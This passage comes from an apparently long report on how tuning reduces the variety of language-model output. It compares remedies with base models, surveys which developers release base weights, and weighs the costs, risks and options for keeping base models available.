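Four expert annotators also compared the switching method with the tuned model. On NoveltyBench, they rated the switching method's quality at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the tuned model, and found its answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons. Its advantage was smaller on real chat requests, where it scored 3.83 against 3.44 for quality and was judged more diverse in 64% of comparisons. The annotators may not have seen the tuned model at its best, because Wang and colleagues chose outputs with nearly equal automatic quality scores. The tuned model's score was 5.93, well below the 7.62 it got at its normal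 settings in the first test, though the two scores come from different sets of prompts.

The method requires a developer to run two models, and high thresholds sometimes end an answer too early. Wang and colleagues also warn that, without filters, more varied output could include more harmful text, a particular concern when an untuned model writes part of it.

In a simpler arrangement, a base model would write rough drafts and a tuned model would choose and polish the best ones. Published tests of this are hard to find. The main risk is that the tuned model would rewrite unusual drafts into its usual answers, so a test would have to measure diversity after the polishing. Pooling finished answers from both models did poorly in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where the better of two methods for blending the models' outputs or probabilities provided only 1.5% of the best trade-offs.

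### Comparisons with a base model

Most of these experiments show an improvement over an ordinary tuned model, which is easier than matching a base model's variety.

| Remedy | What it requires | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | A model that accepts the setting | Tuned and base models |
| Verbalized sampling | A prompt | Tuned models; a base model on poems |
| Random string | A prompt and a capable model | Tuned models; a random-number generator |
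| DARLING | Weights and further training | Other trained models |
| MARA | Weights and further training | Ordinary reward training |
| Learned notes | A small trained model | Models trained for diversity |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Weights and many human answers | People |
| Merging | Weights of both models | Tuned and base models |
| Switching | Both models running | Tuned and base models |

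Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems with the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Diversity, measured as average embedding distance, was 45.4% for the base model. After DPO, it was 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Changing the prompt therefore recovered more than half of the lost diversity, but the base model was still about 50% more diverse.

At some splits, merged models had more varied wording than the base model on many tasks, but more varied meanings only in Qwen2.5's stories. Sumita and colleagues measured quality only for translations and summaries, so some of this variety may have been incoherence. The switching method clearly offered better trade-offs between quality and diversity than the base model alone. But when diversity was measured by meaning, the base model still provided 16% of the best trade-offs, probably those with the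 most diversity and the lowest quality.

Base models have other strengths that these tests barely cover, such as predicting how people behave. Zhang, Yu and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1 matched the human spread of donations about as well as a small model fine-tuned on real conversations, but they didn't test a base model. For mathematics and code, *PRISM* (2026) reports a training method that adds a control for producing varied attempts and preserves diversity during reinforcement learning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that select different kinds of answer. If such controls work as well as sampling a base model hundreds of times, they would weaken the case for using base models in search.

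Merging and switching need the base model's weights, so their success is a reason to keep base models available. The prompting methods work with only a tuned model. They and the learned notes are the only remedies here that a customer can apply to a closed model that doesn't let users set the temperature.

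## Keeping base models available: present practice and the arguments

As of late 2026, several families of open models still include base versions, but the companies behind the best-known assistants don't release theirs.

### Which developers publish base models

| Family | Base weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Published | Published, with a version from each stage |
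| Gemma 4 (Google) | Published | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 | Published | Published |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Published | Published |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Published in several sizes | Published |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Withheld | Withheld |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Withheld | Published |
| Current GPT, Claude and Gemini models | Withheld | Withheld |

The Allen Institute's releases are the most useful for research, because they let Karouzos and colleagues follow one model through every stage of tuning. Google's are more limited, since the company publishes base versions of Gemma, its family of small open models, but not of Gemini. The Gemma 4 release includes pre-trained and instruction-tuned variants in five sizes of up to 31 billion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*.

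DeepSeek lists downloads for two much larger base models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Most of the comparisons in earlier sections used models of 72 billion parameters or fewer, so a team with enough hardware could now test whether tuning also narrows the output of a model more than twenty times that size, though only 49 billion of the larger model's parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek lists only a base and a finished version of each model, so the test would measure the total effect of tuning rather than the effect of each stage.

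For some models, outsiders can't tell which base model the developer started from. The August 2026 update of the European Open Source AI Index listed the base as unknown for xAI's Grok 2 and Reka AI's Reka Flash, and put a question mark beside its entry for MiniMax-M2.5.

Alibaba's practice of releasing base models may be changing. For Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published base versions in at least four sizes. After Qwen3.6-27B came out, a user asked for its base version on the model's download page. By early June the request had drawn four reactions, while two requests for larger models had drawn 24 and 29, so demand for base models looks real but small. In December, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model with adjustable reasoning and mentions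 no base version, though Alibaba could still publish one. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that the company did not release the weights of its flagship, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. DeepSeek may also become more cautious. TechNode reported in December that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't sell access to the base versions of their current flagship models, though some outside researchers may have private agreements to use them.

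### What users lost when OpenAI withdrew a base model

Until 2023, OpenAI let outsiders use code-davinci-002, the base model that researchers at Conjecture compared with two tuned models. In March of that year, OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would shut the model down. Researchers objected that this would stop them from repeating published experiments, and OpenAI then kept access open through a programme for approved researchers.

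Some writers also preferred the old model. Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and Simon Rich edited *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of poems by code-davinci-002. West and Potts note that the editors maintain that newer, more heavily tuned models write worse poems. The editors chose which of the old model's poems to print, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, their view agrees with the result of a contest West and Potts later ran, in which a base model's poems won for originality.

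### What "base" now means

Many recent base models have been trained on text that resembles tuning data, although the name "base model" suggests training on ordinary text alone. For Olmo 3, this text was part of the midtraining data, which made up less than 2% of all training tokens but came near the end, so only the training on long documents followed to dilute its effect.

Qwen3.5's base models have also had some preparation for chat. Qwen calls the 35-billion-parameter version "pre-trained only" but also trained its control tokens, the markers in its chat template. The model stores a table of 2,048 numbers for each of the 248,320 tokens in its vocabulary, about 509 million in total. Because the markers already have useful entries, a developer can tune the model for chat without adjusting the table, which takes less computing power. But a model can learn what a marker means only from text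 that contains it, so this base model has probably seen at least some text in chat format.

Developers can find it hard to learn how much of this training a base model has had. One who wanted to do all the tuning independently asked about it on the page where Qwen distributes the smaller Qwen3.5-9B-Base, because Qwen described the model as "pre-trained only" but also gave its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The second entry may be a copying mistake, since Qwen lists only pre-training for the 35-billion-parameter version. The difference matters to anyone testing a new tuning method, because they could mistake the effects of earlier instruction training for effects of the new method.

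Even a developer who adds no instruction data can't easily keep a base model free of chatbots' influence. Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemma 4's pretraining data, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. By then, chatbots had written a good deal of the text on the web.

All this makes a recent base model easier to prompt but less useful as a baseline for measuring the effects of tuning. Developers could help by saying what kinds of instruction-like data they used and by publishing a version saved before they added it.

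### Reasons to keep base models

Some people need many different answers and don't mind throwing most of them away. A novelist collecting strange opening lines loses little if nine out of ten are useless, as long as the tenth is something a tuned model wouldn't have written. The same is true of a program that searches for a proof and can check each attempt.

A base model's variety depends on the prompt, which complicates this argument. Fortier and colleagues found that a friendly opening phrase was enough to narrow base models' metaphors, and they argue that changes made after pretraining may not be enough to prevent convergence. Changing the pretraining data may not be a simple answer either, because in a preliminary analysis the frequency of phrases in the pretraining text didn't by itself predict where models converged. If base models already have this tendency to converge, keeping them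 preserves less variety than their supporters hope. But someone who knows how to prompt a base model can still get varied answers from it.

Researchers need base models to find out what tuning does. If a company compared its own base and tuned models privately and published the results, outsiders would have to trust its choice of tests, and it would be unlikely to run every test that someone else might think of. Shapira and colleagues could test how well models from 23 families predict what people do only because the developers had left the base versions available, mostly for other purposes. They also note that nearly all research using language models in place of people relies on tuned models, so without the base versions, the tuned models' weakness in long games might have gone unnoticed.

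Shapira and colleagues point to another possible drawback of tuning, citing earlier work that found calibration got worse as models were tuned. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. Someone who wants to use a model's probabilities rather than the text it writes may therefore have a reason to prefer the base version.

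A base model is also a starting point for other kinds of tuning. Qwen lists fine-tuning first among the intended uses of its base model and advises against "direct interaction". A developer may want to train a model that answers surveys as different people would, or one that writes in an unusual style, without first undoing an assistant's habits.

Most developers want an assistant, however, and can save effort by starting from one. The model-sharing site Hugging Face recorded about 11,500 downloads of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base in a month but only 14 fine-tuned versions. That count leaves out any versions that developers kept private. It also understates a base model's value for research, where one team's new training method can change how others tune models.

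The argument about taste is harder to settle with experiments. A company that tunes an assistant decides what counts as a good answer, and the assistant then applies that judgement for millions of people. Karouzos and colleagues cite work showing that RLHF with a single reward can also exaggerate a majority preference until it almost completely dominates. If the base model is still available, another company or a university can tune it to different preferences.

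But a base model still reflects its developer's choices about which text to include. Google DeepMind, for example, says it filtered Gemma's pretraining data for quality and safety according to its own policies. People who write a lot online also have more influence on a base model than people who don't. Keeping a base model available therefore protects against the choices a company makes during tuning, but not against those it made earlier. To protect against those, people need base models from several developers with different data.

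### Reasons against, and replies

The most serious objection is that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Models get most of their refusal training during tuning, so a base model may continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one, and it may produce abuse that nobody asked for. The risk grows with the model's abilities, so publishing a two-billion-parameter base model is much less risky than publishing the base version of a leading assistant.

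Developers can reduce this risk before tuning begins by removing dangerous material from the training data. Google DeepMind filtered child sexual abuse material and some personal information out of Gemma's training data. Stan reports that for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba kept data about defending computer systems but removed data meant to improve the model's skill at attacking them. If a model hasn't learned a dangerous skill, it matters less whether the model would refuse to use it. However, filters miss some material, and a lot of knowledge has both harmful and ordinary uses.

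Withholding the base model also gives less protection when a company has already published the tuned one, because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to behave differently. For Gemma or DeepSeek V4, publishing the base model may add only a little to the risk the company has already accepted. This argument doesn't apply to closed models, because nobody outside the company has either set of weights.

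Base models are also difficult to use, and most people would give up after a few attempts. Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their comparison of training stages because getting coherent answers would have required special prompts for each task. Shapira and colleagues had similar trouble with loosely worded prompts.

Software can do some of this work, for instance by adding example answers to each request, as Lake and colleagues did. However, this made the answers more alike, and anything that makes a base model resemble an assistant is likely to do the same. A writing tool could avoid the problem by having the model continue the opening of the user's manuscript, and a survey research tool could do so by formatting the prompt as an interview transcript. Each use would need its own design, which is reasonable for a specialised product but less so for a general one.

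Running a base model for the public costs money, and few users would share the cost. DeepSeek's larger base model needs about 1.6 terabytes of memory, at roughly one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200, a common chip for this work, has 141 gigabytes, so holding the model in memory takes at least twelve chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that comes to about $315,000 a year, which is about $3 each for 100,000 users but more than $3,000 each for 100. Even small base models may not attract enough customers. None of the hosting companies connected to Hugging Face runs Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, although only 3 billion of its parameters are active at a time.

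Storing a model is far cheaper than running it, since the same 1.6 terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive. The cost of serving is a good reason not to offer every base model as a permanent public service, but it doesn't justify deleting one or withholding its weights from people who would pay to run it themselves.

Finally, better tuning may make base models unnecessary. Several of the remedies described earlier recover much of the lost variety, and some newer training methods aim to prevent the loss. A company that expects these methods to work may see little point in maintaining two models.

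Few experiments so far have compared the remedies for lost diversity with a base model. Developers also design these remedies around properties they already measure, such as the number of distinct answers to a prompt. A method could restore that number and still leave the model worse than the base model at predicting how people bargain. If researchers discover another such loss in five years, they will need the base model to find out whether tuning caused it, and perhaps to redo the tuning.

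### What West and Potts propose

West and Potts propose that alignment techniques "should not be universally applied", because base models did better at the unpredictable tasks they tested. They claim that current tuning methods may erode useful abilities that the original model had. In their ethics statement, however, they write that they "only advocate for the deployment of safe systems to the general public", and add that their work doesn't imply that large, untested base models should be widely available.

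These positions are compatible. Developers can leave some models untuned and still restrict who uses them. West and Potts also refer to safe systems, not aligned models, and a system can include filters and access rules as well as the model. A base model with good enough safeguards could therefore meet their condition. Their experiments don't help decide what counts as good enough, because they measured randomness, success in games and the appeal of poems, but not harm.

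### Four ways to keep both models

**Open weights** allow the widest range of uses. Anyone with suitable hardware can read the model's probabilities, fine-tune it, merge it with the tuned version, or repeat an experiment on the same model years later. But a developer can't take the weights back after discovering a danger, so open release is easiest to justify for models whose abilities are already widely available. This is true of most base models that companies publish today.

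**Vetted research access** lets a company share a stronger model without giving up control of it. Approved researchers send prompts to the company's servers and receive text, ideally with token probabilities. This is enough for most of the comparisons in earlier sections, but not for merging or further training. OpenAI's programme after the 2023 shutdown worked roughly this way. However, the company chooses who studies its model and can end the arrangement. An agreement would be more useful if it guaranteed access to a fixed version for several years and let researchers publish unfavourable results. Vetted access would also leave out novelists and others who have a good use for a base model but no research project.

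**A filtered service** could reach those people. The base model would continue the user's text, and separate programs would check both the prompt and the output before the user saw the result. Filters miss some harmful text and block some harmless text. Suppose one output in a thousand is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones but also blocks 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would let through one harmful text and block 99 harmful and about 2,000 harmless ones, so about 95% of the blocked texts would be harmless. If the filter tends to mistake unusual writing for dangerous writing, those 2,000 texts will include much of what the user came for. The company would have to measure the variety of the text that passes the filter as well as the variety of what the model writes. It would also need to serve the model without a chat template.

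At a minimum, a company could practice **preservation without release**, storing the weights along with the software needed to run them and a record of the training data. Outsiders would get no immediate benefit, but the company could use the base model inside its own products, for instance by switching between models to offer a more varied writing mode. It could also open the model to researchers later, when better filters exist or when stronger models have made the old one less of a concern. Preservation costs so little that it is hard to think of a good reason to delete the base version of any widely used model. A stored model needs protection against theft, and a promise to preserve it means little unless someone outside the company can confirm that it still exists.

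A company can combine these approaches. It might publish its small base models, give researchers access to the large ones and store every version.

### Which model for which use

The choice of model depends on the task, and often on how many answers the user wants. In the table, "firmly" means large differences appeared across several models or studies, and "weakly" means the evidence comes from a few small tests or from indirect comparisons.

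| Use | Model the evidence favours | How firmly | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Tuned | Firmly | A base model with example answers in its prompt comes closer but is still less helpful |
| Coding, one or a few attempts | Tuned | Firmly | Many test problems are short exercises |
| Fiction, one finished piece | Tuned | Moderately | Most of the judges were language models |
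| Fiction, original ideas to choose from | Base, or both together | Weakly | The clearest human test used four-line poems |
| Simulating people, overall percentages | Large tuned model | Moderately | The advantage disappears on questions that divide people most |
| Simulating people, separate answers or moves in long games | Base | Moderately | The predictions are still too inaccurate to replace people |
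| Synthetic data | Tuned, with prompts that ask for variety | Weakly | Few studies include a base model |
| Search, a few attempts per problem | Tuned | Firmly | Repeating the same wrong answer limits the gain from extra attempts |
| Search, hundreds of attempts per problem | Base, or a version saved early in tuning | Moderately | Needs a reliable automatic check, and newer training methods may remove the advantage |
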